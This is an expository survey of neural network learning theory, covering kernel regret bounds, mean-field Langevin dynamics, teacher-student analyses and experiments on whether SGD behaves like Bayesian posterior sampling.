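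Experiments with finite networks follow the theory closely. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the networks' outputs matched the formulas throughout training. The exact Bayesian predictions for kernel κ were similar but visibly different. A wide convolutional network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images also behaved much like its linear approximation. The approximation got better with width and worse with more data, so the theory eventually stops applying to a network of fixed width as the dataset grows.

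None of these exact correspondences covers classification with log loss, which is used to train language models. With log loss, the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Gradient descent also may not settle on a final function, since Lee and colleagues saw some of the outputs that determine the class probabilities grow indefinitely.

### The regret of the Gaussian-process mixture

Regret bounds for exact Bayesian learning do cover classification. Kakade, Seeger and Foster, in *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models*, proved that for every sequence of inputs and labels, and every function f with a finite kernel norm, the total log losses in nats satisfy

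L(mixture) ≤ L(f) + ½‖f‖² + ½ ln det(I + cK).

The constant c is an upper bound on the second derivative of the log loss with respect to f(x). It is 1/4 for yes-or-no labels whose log-odds are f(x), and 1/σ² for real-valued labels with Gaussian noise of variance σ².

To understand the kernel norm ‖f‖, split the prior into independent components. Each component is a fixed function φᵢ multiplied by a random coefficient with variance λᵢ, which is called an eigenvalue of the kernel. If f is the sum of the functions aᵢφᵢ, then

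‖f‖² = Σᵢ aᵢ²/λᵢ.

A function is expensive if it has large coefficients where the prior expects small ones.

The proof resembles the argument about neighborhoods for the coin of unknown bias, but with a soft boundary. For any distribution Q over functions, the mixture's loss is at most the average loss of functions drawn from Q, plus the relative entropy between Q and the prior. Seeger, Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Information Consistency of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, choose a Q centered on f, with less variance than the prior at the inputs seen so far. Moving the center from zero to f adds ½‖f‖² to the relative entropy. Reducing the variance also adds to the relative entropy, while the remaining variance raises the average loss. With the best choice of Q, the last two increases add up to at most half the log-determinant.

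Ordinary linear models are a special case. For d-dimensional inputs of length at most 1, half the log-determinant is at most (d/2) ln(1 + cn/d). With ten dimensions, yes-or-no labels and 10,000 examples, this is at most 28 nats, or 0.003 nats per example. A target whose weight vector has length 10 adds 50 nats over all the examples.

For Gaussian noise, the bound becomes an equality for the f that minimizes L(f) + ½‖f‖², so the mixture's total loss exceeds that minimum by exactly ½ ln det(I + K/σ²), whatever the labels are. Kakade and colleagues use this to prove that no other predictor can guarantee a smaller excess. Any other predictor must give some sequence of labels a lower probability than the mixture does, and on that sequence its loss exceeds the minimum by more than the mixture's does.

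The bound is not useful for a typical function drawn from the prior. Under the prior, aᵢ²/λᵢ averages 1 for every i, so a random draw has infinite kernel norm when there are infinitely many components. But Seeger and colleagues note that, with Gaussian noise, the expected regret averaged over functions drawn from the prior is exactly half the log-determinant.

### Rates on a sphere

The log-determinant depends on the inputs. If the kernel's correlations fade with distance, an adversary can place all the inputs far apart. Each label then gives almost no information about the others, and the regret can grow in proportion to n. On a sphere, the regret can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely, because new inputs eventually have to lie close to old ones.

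We can estimate the growth by counting components. On a sphere, the components φᵢ are the spherical harmonics, which play the role that sine waves play on a line. Their degree k says how rapidly they vary. Bietti and Bach give the two facts we need:

- There are about k^(d−2) harmonics of degree k, and so about k^(d−1) up to that degree.
- The eigenvalues at high degrees fall like k^(−d−2) for the Gaussian-process kernel κ and like k^(−d) for the tangent kernel κ_T.

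After n examples, a component with eigenvalue λ adds about ½ ln(1 + cnλ) to the regret bound, which is negligible once λ is well below 1/n. So for κ, only components of degree up to about n^(1/(d+2)) matter, and there are about n^((d−1)/(d+2)) of them. For κ_T, the degree limit is about n^(1/d), which leaves about n^((d−1)/d) components. *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) proves upper bounds with these exponents, up to logarithmic factors, for every placement of n inputs on the sphere.

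In ten dimensions, the log-determinant thus grows at most like n^0.75 for κ and n^0.9 for κ_T. The average excess loss falls like n^(−0.25) for κ and n^(−0.1) for κ_T, so halving it takes 16 times as much data for κ and 1,024 times as much for κ_T.

| Input dimension d | Data needed to halve the bound, κ | Data needed to halve the bound, κ_T |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 16 times | 1,024 times |
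| 40 | 16,384 times | 1.1 trillion times |

The tangent kernel's rate is slower partly because its bound covers rougher functions. Two inputs 0.1 radians apart have a correlation of 0.979 under κ_T, compared with 0.995 under κ. Smoother activations give faster rates, but for smaller classes of functions. If the neurons square the ReLU's output, for instance, the tangent kernel gets the same exponent that κ has with the ordinary ReLU. Vakili and colleagues tested their related bounds on prediction error using synthetic functions in two to four dimensions and up to 8,192 examples, and the measured rates agreed with the theory.

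Real data can be much easier than these rates suggest. The images in MNIST have 784 pixels, so by the formula for κ, halving the excess loss would take 2²⁶² times as much data. Yet Bietti and Bach classified 98.6% of the test images correctly with this kernel after training on 50,000 examples. Images of digits fill a tiny part of the sphere, and the bound uses the matrix K for the actual inputs, so the bound may be far below its worst case on real data.

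A smaller prior also helps. Multiply the kernel by a factor s below 1, which shrinks the random starting functions. The squared norm of f then grows by a factor of 1/s, while half the log-determinant is at most ½csn, because ln(1 + a) is never more than a and the diagonal entries of K are all 1. If the target has norm B, the best choice is s = B/√(cn), and the whole regret bound becomes

B√(cn).

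This bound grows only like √n in any number of dimensions, so four times as much data halves the bound per example. With B = 10, yes-or-no labels and a million examples, the bound is 5,000 nats, or 0.005 nats per example. The learner only needs to know n and B roughly in advance.

Gradient descent has a guarantee with a similar rate. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) quotes a bound by Cao and Gu for networks with L layers trained by SGD. The bound is of order L · √(yᵀK_T⁻¹y / n), where yᵀK_T⁻¹y is the squared kernel norm of the smoothest function that fits all the labels. It falls like 1/√n if this norm stays constant as n grows. If the labels contain noise, the norm grows with n, and the bound may be useless.

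So the high dimension need not hurt the exponent. It hurts through B, because functions that look simple can have enormous kernel norms.

### How fast gradient descent converges

The rates above concern the amount of data. The number of training steps is a separate question, and the kernel answers it too. With squared loss and very small steps, Lee and colleagues give the error on the training examples after time t as

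f_t(X) − y = e^(−ηK_T t) · (f₀(X) − y),

where η is the learning rate. Along each eigenvector of K_T, the error shrinks like e^(−ηλt), with λ the corresponding eigenvalue of the matrix. The smallest eigenvalue therefore sets the time until the network fits everything. When only the last layer learns, K takes the place of K_T.

The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, because steps that are too large overshoot. Suppose the eigenvalues range from 0.01 to 1,000 and the learning rate is 0.001. One step removes the error along the top eigenvector, but each step multiplies the error along the bottom one by 1 − 0.00001. Reducing that error a hundredfold takes about 460,000 steps.

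High-degree harmonics have small eigenvalues, so the network learns the broad shape of a function first and the fine detail last. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, before the network starts to fit noise. But a network stopped early is no longer a sample from the noiseless posterior, because parts of its initial function remain at the training inputs.

Learning with κ takes less data than learning with the tangent kernel κ_T, but more steps. In ten dimensions, doubling the degree of a high-degree component makes it 4,096 (2¹²) times slower to learn under κ, but only 1,024 (2¹⁰) times slower under κ_T. Bietti and Bach found a related effect in four dimensions, where κ_T could do better than κ on large data sets when they ruled out very weak regularization, as a limited training budget would. κ should therefore suit a learner with little data and plenty of computing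 time, while κ_T might suit one with plenty of data and little computing time.

### The price of a fixed kernel

Both kernels are fixed before the first example arrives. The hidden layer provides a huge set of random features, and training changes only how they are combined. The log-determinant in the regret bound therefore depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so nothing the learner discovers about the target reduces how much the remaining examples add to it.

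Suppose the target is a spherical harmonic of degree 4 that depends on a single direction in a 100-dimensional input and has a typical size of 1. Someone who knew the direction would have to learn only the few coefficients of a polynomial in one variable. But κ depends only on the angle between inputs, so it treats all directions alike and gives every harmonic of the same degree the same prior variance. The total variance is 1 and there are 4,416,225 harmonics of degree 4 in 100 dimensions, so each has an eigenvalue of at most 1/4,416,225. The target's kernel norm B is therefore at least 2,101. For yes-or-no labels, the bound B√(cn) guarantees an average excess loss of 0.1 nats only after about 110 million examples.

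The situation is worse for a single ReLU neuron, which the regret bound does not cover even though the network can represent it. Bietti and Bach describe the functions with a finite norm under κ as having well-behaved derivatives up to order d/2 + 1, which is order six in ten dimensions. A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its second derivative is infinite, so its kernel norm is infinite. The mixture can still approximate the neuron by smoother functions, but their kernel norms grow as the approximation improves.

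Extra layers don't help fully connected ReLU networks. Bietti and Bach prove that the eigenvalues of both kernels fall at the same rate at any depth, and only the constants change. On MNIST, the accuracy of κ stayed between 98.60% and 98.67% for networks of two to five layers. Their theorem does not cover convolutional networks, and infinitely wide attention layers need a separate analysis.

How much real networks gain by changing their features depends on the architecture. In earlier experiments that Lee and colleagues cite, infinitely wide networks matched or beat finite ones in many fully connected designs, but did worse in convolutional networks without pooling. In the cases where finite networks win, a fixed kernel can't fully explain how they learn. Dividing the output by √m holds the kernel fixed here, while the mean-field scaling that Vaintrob and Hänni use lets it change.

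## Shallow networks that learn features

Under the mean-field scaling, which divides the output of a two-layer network by its width m, the hidden weights have to move by an amount that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Under the √m scaling, as *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* notes, they move by only about 1/√m. Theorists have analysed feature learning mainly by proving convergence rates for noisy gradient descent on very wide layers and by calculating the error of exact Bayesian learning when width, input dimension and data grow together.

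### Neurons as a probability distribution

Write the network as

f(x) = (1/m) · Σᵣ h(θᵣ, x),

where θᵣ lists the weights of neuron r and h is that neuron's output. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so the function depends only on how the θᵣ are distributed. In the limit of infinite width, a probability distribution μ replaces the list of neurons, and f_μ(x) is the average of h(θ, x) over θ drawn from μ.

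This makes the loss convex. If half of a network's neurons come from network A and half from network B, its output is the average of theirs, so its log loss or squared loss is at most the average of theirs. Averaging the weights of A and B gives no such guarantee. Gradient descent can still get stuck, because it moves neurons continuously and can't delete one and create another elsewhere. Adding noise removes this obstacle.

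At each step, noisy gradient descent moves every neuron down the gradient, shrinks its weights slightly, and adds Gaussian noise with variance 2ητ to each weight. Here η is the step size and τ is the temperature. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, study the limit of many neurons and small steps, in which the distribution μ flows downhill on

J(μ) = L(μ) + τ · D(μ‖ν).

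L(μ) is the average training loss, D is the relative entropy, and ν is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ/γ for each weight, where γ is the strength of the weight decay. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and noise spreads the distribution out. Together they add up to the relative entropy from ν, apart from a constant.

The minimizer μ* satisfies

μ*(θ) ∝ ν(θ) · exp(−V(θ)/τ),

where V(θ) is the rate at which the training loss would change if we added a little more of neuron θ. This looks like Bayes' rule for one neuron, with ν as the prior. But V depends on what all the other neurons compute, and therefore on μ* itself.

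### How close the minimizer is to a posterior

To compare noisy gradient descent with Bayes' rule, we need the distribution of the whole network. Nitanda (2024), in *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks*, gives the distribution that a network of m neurons settles into when the steps are very small. Its density is proportional to

ν(θ₁) · … · ν(θₘ) · exp(−(m/τ) · average training loss).

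With log loss in nats, a Bayesian posterior has the same form, except that the number of examples n replaces m/τ, so the two agree only if τ = m/n. If we double the width and keep τ fixed, each example counts as if it had occurred twice. Vaintrob and Hänni deliberately did the same by multiplying the training error by the width.

At τ = m/n, J(μ*) also approximates the average log loss of the exact Bayesian mixture. Suppose every neuron's output is between −b and b, and let c again bound the second derivative of the log loss. Nitanda's main theorem then implies that the mixture's average log loss on the n labels is between J(μ*) and J(μ*) + cb²/(2m). For yes-or-no labels, c is 1/4, so with 1,000 neurons and b = 4 the gap is at most 0.002 nats per label.

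Since μ* minimizes J, we also get a regret bound. For every sequence of labelled examples and every distribution μ, the mixture's regret against f_μ is at most

m · D(μ‖ν) + cb²n/(2m).

The first term is the regret from arranging m neurons according to μ under the prior, and the second is the regret from using m neurons instead of infinitely many. With the best choice of m, the bound is b√(2cDn), where D is the relative entropy D(μ‖ν). Like the bound for a fixed kernel, it grows as √n, but D takes the place of the kernel norm.

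This helps when the target depends on one unknown direction in a 100-dimensional input. If the prior variance is 1, restricting a neuron's 99 irrelevant weights to a tenth of their usual spread adds about 179 nats to D. If the rest of μ brings D to 200 nats and b is 4, the bound guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.1 nats after 160,000 examples, using 40 neurons. For a degree-4 function of one direction in the same dimension, the fixed-kernel bound required about 110 million examples. The targets differ, so this comparison is rough, but the gap has a general explanation. The number of nats needed to single out a direction grows in proportion to the dimension d, while the number of degree-4 harmonics grows like d⁴.

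This is a guarantee for exact Bayesian learning. Noisy gradient descent inherits it only if it runs long enough to reach the posterior.

### How fast noisy gradient descent converges

Nitanda and colleagues and, independently, Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved that after training time t (the number of steps times the step size)

J(μₜ) − J(μ*) ≤ e^(−2τρt) · (J(μ₀) − J(μ*)).

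The constant ρ comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, which limits how much barriers can slow a random walk. The proof has three steps.

1. At any moment, replace μ* on the right-hand side of its equation with the current distribution μₜ. This gives a target distribution, and J falls at a rate of τ² times the average squared slope of the log ratio between μₜ and this target.
2. By the log-Sobolev inequality, that average is at least 2ρ times the relative entropy between μₜ and the target.
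3. Because the loss is convex in μ, τ times this relative entropy is at least J(μₜ) − J(μ*). The gap therefore shrinks at a relative rate of at least 2τρ.

For yes-or-no labels and smooth neurons with outputs between −b and b, Chizat shows that ρ is at least (γ/τ)e^(−2b/τ). The guaranteed convergence rate is then 2γe^(−2b/τ), which quickly approaches zero as the temperature τ falls. With b = 1 and γ = 0.1, the times needed to reduce the gap tenfold at this rate are as follows.

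| Temperature τ | Training time that guarantees a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 629 |
| 0.2 | 254,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 billion |
| 0.05 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |

A Bayesian posterior usually requires a low temperature. In the example with 40 neurons and 160,000 examples, τ = m/n is 0.00025, so the convergence theorem's time bound contains a factor of e^32,000. That bound is too large to be useful in practice, although the regret bound is still useful in this example.

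These are upper bounds on the time, and real training may be much faster. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) gives a better rate near the minimizer, but at low temperatures it is typically faster only by a factor of about 1/τ, which is small compared with an exponential factor. Nitanda suspects that exponential time may be unavoidable in general, since training a network is a hard non-convex problem. For ordinary Langevin training of finite networks, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) describes an earlier convergence rate that depends on a log-Sobolev constant, which necessarily worsens exponentially as the temperature falls.

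Lowering the temperature gradually doesn't avoid the problem. Chizat proves that the training loss approaches its minimum if τ falls like α/log t for a large enough α. On this schedule, halving the temperature requires squaring the elapsed time. In the special case where the neurons don't interact, convergence can fail on a faster schedule. But in a two-dimensional test problem with 50 particles, Chizat lowered the temperature much faster than the theory allows and still got consistently better results than gradient descent without noise.

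Finite width is a smaller problem. Early bounds on the difference between a finite network and the infinite limit grew exponentially with training time. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (2022) removed that growth, but its error bound, of order τ/(ρm), still divides by the tiny constant ρ. In Nitanda's bound, the width contributes only cb²/(2m), whatever ρ is, so with b = 1 and yes-or-no labels, 125 neurons keep this error below 0.001 nats. These results depend on the noise. According to *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025), most existing results for training without noise do not control the error of a finite network well enough to transfer guarantees from the infinite one.

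The convergence theorems assume nothing about where the data come from, but they restrict the network. Chizat points out that they don't cover a standard ReLU network with trainable outgoing weights, because its neurons are neither bounded nor smooth. The theorems also describe only how well the network fits the training data, not how well it predicts new data.

### Recovering hidden directions

The available results on prediction for new data assume much more. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each input x is drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions and that its label is σ(w* · x) plus bounded noise, where w* is an unknown direction. The learner's neurons use the same function σ, which must be smooth and bounded, and only the hidden directions are trainable.

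At low temperature, the learned distribution concentrates near w*, even though the entropy term pushes the neurons apart. If the lowest-degree component of σ is even, that component is the same for w* and −w*, and the neurons may gather around both. The expected squared error on new inputs falls as d/n, up to logarithmic factors, and as Md/n when there are M hidden directions.

A kernel method with random, untrained features has an error of at least about dᵏ/n times the noise variance, where k is the lowest degree among the components of σ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if d = 100, k = 3 and the noise variance is 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 examples with feature learning and 100 million without it.

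The method again requires long training. The error bound includes a term of about τd, so the temperature τ has to be around 1/n to reach the rate d/n. The theorem describes the distribution in the limit of long training, and Shang and colleagues estimate that this takes time exponential in n. Their result also requires the learner to have the right σ. They construct targets that depend on one direction through a different function, and the same method does not adapt to these targets.

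### Data from a random teacher

The other approach is to ignore training and work out how well any learner could do. In the usual teacher-student setting, a teacher network with random weights labels random inputs. The student knows the teacher's architecture, the distribution of its weights and the amount of noise, but not the weights themselves. The student's Bayesian mixture uses the distribution that produced the teacher as its prior, so no learner has a lower expected loss, averaged over teachers. The error of this mixture is called the Bayes-optimal error.

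If the width m grows in proportion to the input dimension d, a two-layer network has about md weights, which is proportional to d². A few times d examples can't determine that many weights, so the interesting behavior starts when the number of examples n is also proportional to d². For d = 1,000 and m = 500, that means hundreds of thousands of examples.

The analysis of deep linear networks does not need the teacher assumption. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) derives exact formulas for the posterior that hold for any training set, if the network has one output and fits the labels without noise. Such a network can only compute functions of the form w · x. With Gaussian random weights, every direction of w is equally likely, and depth affects only the distribution of the length of w.

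The posterior mean is therefore the shortest w that fits the data at every depth, but extra layers change the learner's uncertainty. Hanin and Zlokapa found that the posterior depends on an effective depth, the number of hidden layers times the number of examples divided by the width. For example, a network with ten hidden layers of width 1,000 and 500 training examples has an effective depth of 5. In the limit of infinite depth, the posterior is the same as that of a shallow network with the prior variance that makes the observed labels most probable. Depth therefore allows a very limited kind of feature learning, in which the learner infers one number, the scale of the function, from the data.

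With quadratic activations, the learner has much more to find. The network computes

f(x) = (1/m) · Σᵣ (wᵣ · x)² = xᵀSx, where S = (1/m) · Σᵣ wᵣwᵣᵀ.

The function depends only on the symmetric matrix S, and many different sets of neurons give the same S, so the data can't determine the individual neurons. If m is smaller than d, S has about md − m²/2 free parameters, or 375,000 for d = 1,000 inputs and m = 500 neurons.

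Maillard and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, derived the Bayes-optimal error for this case with Gaussian inputs. Without noise, the error reaches zero once the number of examples matches the number of free parameters, to leading order. They also gave an efficient algorithm that attains the optimal error in the limit of large d. It alternates between estimating S from the labels and removing noise from its eigenvalues. In their noiseless experiments, averaging the predictions from many random starts of gradient descent gave the same error as the Bayesian mixture.

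### When the learner identifies neurons

Other activations add terms of higher degree, which make the problem harder. With 1,000 inputs, an arbitrary quadratic form has about 500,000 coefficients to estimate, and an arbitrary cubic form has about 167 million. But a teacher with 500 neurons has only 500,000 incoming weights, and these determine the terms of every degree. On the order of d² examples contain enough information to determine the cubic part, but only a learner that finds the teacher's actual neurons can use it.

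*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) calculates what the optimal learner does in this situation. With few examples relative to d², it learns certain combinations of the teacher's weights without matching any individual neuron. The error falls slowly and does not depend on how the teacher's weights are distributed. Beyond a critical ratio n/d², the learner's neurons line up with the teacher's, and the error drops abruptly. The paper calls this the specialization transition. Its formulas are approximations from statistical physics, not theorems.

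Barbier and colleagues warn that practical algorithms may fail to find the specialized solution even when the data determine it. The learner would then stay at the higher error of the unspecialized solution. In the quadratic case, however, there are no individual neurons to find, and an efficient algorithm reaches the optimum.

If the labels are noisy and the excess loss stays constant until n is a sizeable multiple of d², the regret against the teacher by then is also of order d², comparable to the number of weights. An algorithm that never specializes keeps a constant excess loss, so its regret grows in proportion to n.

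These calculations give precise answers because the labels come from a network drawn from the prior. We know of no such network for text or photographs, so the error formulas may not apply. The regret bounds for the mixture still hold, but we can't use the teacher-student calculations to find how much prior probability lies near a good predictor of real data.

### A lower bound from prior probability

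Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, drop the random teacher and ask how much data a Bayesian network needs to learn a given target y. They measure success by the alignment A, which is the average of f(x)y(x) over inputs divided by the average of y(x)². A small squared error requires A to be close to 1.

Suppose the learner assumes Gaussian noise of variance σ², and let k be the average squared error of random networks on the training examples. For any alignment α, the posterior probability of reaching it satisfies

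ln P(A ≥ α | data) ≤ nk/(2σ²) + ln P(A ≥ α),

where the last probability is under the prior. The proof is short. The data can't increase the unnormalized weight of any function, so the posterior probability is at most the prior probability divided by the normalizing constant. And by Jensen's inequality, that constant is at least e^(−nk/(2σ²)). To make a high alignment likely, the learner therefore needs at least about

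n ≥ (2σ²/k) · ln(1/P(A ≥ α))

examples. If a random network has a probability of e^(−10,000) of aligning with the target, and σ² = 1 and k = 2, the learner needs at least 10,000 examples. The logarithm of an inverse prior probability has so far served as an upper bound on regret. Here it also sets a minimum amount of data.

The remaining task is to estimate that probability. Rubin and colleagues do so by comparing the ways in which a random network could happen to compute the target, and taking the least improbable one. In their networks, a neuron's weight along a particular direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√d under the prior. For the neuron to specialize, this weight must be around 1, which is √d standard deviations from zero and costs about d/2 nats. If M neurons in a layer of N specialize, the cost is of order

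Md + N/M,

where the second term is the cost of producing a large enough output from only M useful neurons. The best choice is M = √(N/d), for a total of order √(Nd). For a cubic target, a network whose hidden layers keep their random features has a cost of order d³. With d = 100 and N = 1,000, the estimates are about 300 and 1,000,000, before constants.

When N grows in proportion to d, this predicts that the amount of data needed does too. In experiments on two-layer networks with a cubic target, the number of examples needed and the number of specialized neurons both followed the predicted scaling. Specialization can appear suddenly as the amount of data increases, as it does in the calculations of Barbier and colleagues.

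Rubin and colleagues also apply the method to a single softmax attention layer with context length L and a cubic target. For a fixed number of attention heads, the method's estimate is of order √(Ld³) with specialization and Ld³ without it, or about 2,000 and 4 million when L = 1,000 and d = 16. Their experiments match the smaller estimate's dependence on L.

The inequality holds for any training set, but the estimates of the prior probability are heuristic and mostly use Gaussian inputs as a baseline. The inequality also becomes uninformative as the assumed noise goes to zero. It can be vacuous under mean-field scaling, because a network may fit the training examples without aligning with the target on other inputs.

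## Whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling

The regret bounds for exact Bayesian learning would apply more directly to real networks if gradient descent amounted to drawing a function from the posterior. To make this precise, fix a training set S and train the same architecture many times from random starting weights. Let P_SGD(f | S) be the probability that a run ends at the function f. The claim is that, for every f that fits S,

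P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the weight prior's probability of f, and P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. The right-hand side is the posterior probability of f. The two sides are equal for infinitely wide networks that train only their last layer on squared loss. For other networks, the evidence is mostly experimental.

### Counting the functions that training finds

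Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the first large comparison. They counted two functions as the same if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which still leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. In the main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times on the same 10,000 images, stopped each run after the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each labelling came up. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that describes the infinitely wide version of the network.

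The two distributions were close. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. Each function's two probabilities usually agreed within a factor of ten, which is a small difference given that the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The functions that both methods found had 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

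Agreement within a factor of ten is enough for a regret bound. If training reaches the correct labelling with probability at least a tenth of that labelling's posterior probability, a forecaster that averages over many training runs has a total log loss on the 100 test labels at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, higher than the Bayesian mixture's. The bound does not cover a single trained network. If the network assigns probability 1 to each label it predicts, its log loss becomes infinite at its first mistake.

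The correlation was also strong for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. But the choice of optimizer and its settings had measurable effects. With the optimizer Adam and log loss, the fully connected network's test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size went from 32 to 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size brought the error down to 2.14%. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or learning rate, so it can't match all of these results exactly.

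Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by the enormous differences in prior probability between functions. A function that takes up far more of the weight space than its rivals probably also has a larger basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. This argument is heuristic, but it correctly implies that the match should weaken when the differences are smaller. When they randomized 20% of the training labels, the posterior favored low-error functions much less strongly. The functions that both methods found in this test had 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the probability under training. The test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

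### When the features change

Mingard's 2025 thesis extends the comparison and finds that how closely training matches the posterior depends on the network. For the wide networks of the earlier experiments, a function's probability under training is roughly proportional to its posterior probability raised to a power, and the exponent is usually at or slightly above 1. An exponent above 1 means that training favors the more probable functions more strongly than the posterior does. With an exponent of 1.2, a function 1,000 times as probable as another under the posterior would be about 4,000 times as probable under training.

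The relationship was much weaker for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The trained networks and the Gaussian process had error rates within 1.4 percentage points of each other, but they tended to misclassify different images. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks did so only about 5% of the time. Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning, which does not occur in the Gaussian process.

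This result is evidence against the Gaussian process as a model of training, but not necessarily against Bayesian sampling, because exact Bayesian learning in a finite network, or under the mean-field scaling, can also learn features. To tell whether training departs from Bayesian sampling or only from the Gaussian process, one would have to compare the trained networks with the posterior of the same finite network.

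Another departure from Bayesian sampling improves gradient descent's predictions. When Mingard trained the chaotic tanh network discussed earlier with Adam, it misclassified 9.8% of the MNIST test images, close to the error of the posterior mean and far below that of a single function drawn from the posterior. Mingard attributes this to gradient descent learning the directions with large eigenvalues first, which suppresses the random variation that makes individual samples unreliable. Such a learner samples the posterior poorly, but its predictions are closer to the mixture's than a real sample's would be.

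### Networks found by guessing

In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a "guess and check" method, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. This gives an exact posterior sample. Their paper, *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, argues for the "volume hypothesis" that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that predict new data well take up far more volume than those that don't.

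Guessing is only feasible for tiny data sets, since a random yes-or-no function fits 32 labels about once in four billion tries. According to Chiang's slides, *Loss landscape is all you need* used between 2 and 32 images from two classes and a small convolutional network, LeNet, with over 10,000 weights. This network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Guessed networks nevertheless performed about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar training loss, after normalizing the size of the weights. Without matching the training loss, SGD did much better.

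*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of guessing to the architecture. Its experiments reproduced the result with squared loss, but not when an "unbiased learner" replaced the usual network.

The claim that SGD adds little has held up less well. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) attributes the result behind it to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which produces large outputs. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are close to zero, so SGD stops improving it. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy from these weights, and guessing averaged 82.8%. From standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The change made no difference to guessing, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change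 its classifications.

Wider networks made SGD more accurate but left the accuracy of guessing mostly unchanged, so Peleg and Hein credit the improvement to SGD. Deeper networks made guessing less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. They attribute this to the architecture. They do not conclude that depth hurts in general, since deep networks often do well with more data.

These results show that SGD does not draw fair samples from the posterior when data are scarce, but not that it beats the Bayesian mixture. Peleg and Hein compare SGD with the average accuracy of single guessed networks, and a vote among many such networks could be much more accurate, as it is for the chaotic tanh network.

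The gap also seems to shrink with more data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images from ten classes. Guessing weights would take far too long at this size, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time. The more often it visits a combination of training and test accuracy, the more strongly it avoids that combination. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, how strongly it avoids each one shows how many weight settings produce it.

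SGD's advantage over a typical random solution generally shrank as the training set grew, in three architectures and on two data sets. This agrees with the 2021 experiments, in which the correlation between training and the posterior strengthened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Pakman and colleagues also describe work by Yang and colleagues (2026) with larger data sets, in which the most common test performance among low-loss weights often matched or beat that of carefully tuned SGD. In one of those cases, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

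### What width and depth do to guessing

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that guessing random weights until some fit the data can fail to generalize when the network is very wide. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, and the network represents this matrix as a product of weight matrices. As the width k grows, the product of random weight matrices approaches a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Measuring one part of such a matrix reveals nothing about the rest, so weights that fit the measurements predict no better than weights drawn without using the data. With Gaussian weights, any advantage over chance is at most of order 1/√k. The theorem also covers activations such as tanh, but not ReLU.

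Gradient descent provably recovers the matrix in the simplest version of this problem, which has two layers and no activation function. However, that theorem requires the variance of the starting weights, apart from the usual scaling with width, to shrink at least as fast as k^(−13.5), while the theorem on guessing assumes it is fixed. The two results therefore differ in the scale of the prior as well as the algorithm, and scale alone can determine whether a very wide Bayesian network learns.

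Depth has the opposite effect here. A product of many random matrices is nearly always close to a matrix of rank one, so the deep prior happens to suit a target of rank one. For such a target, if the product has a fixed norm, the probability that a guessed solution predicts badly falls at least as fast as one over the depth.

There is also a positive result for deep ReLU networks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider weights drawn uniformly from those that fit the data in a network of width W and depth D. If a smaller network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function, the probability of a noticeable error on a new input is at most of order

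wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, compared with about ten million weights in the large network. Earlier results of this kind for deep networks required the weights to come from a discrete set. The proof builds a positive volume of large networks that imitate the small one and tolerate small changes to every weight.

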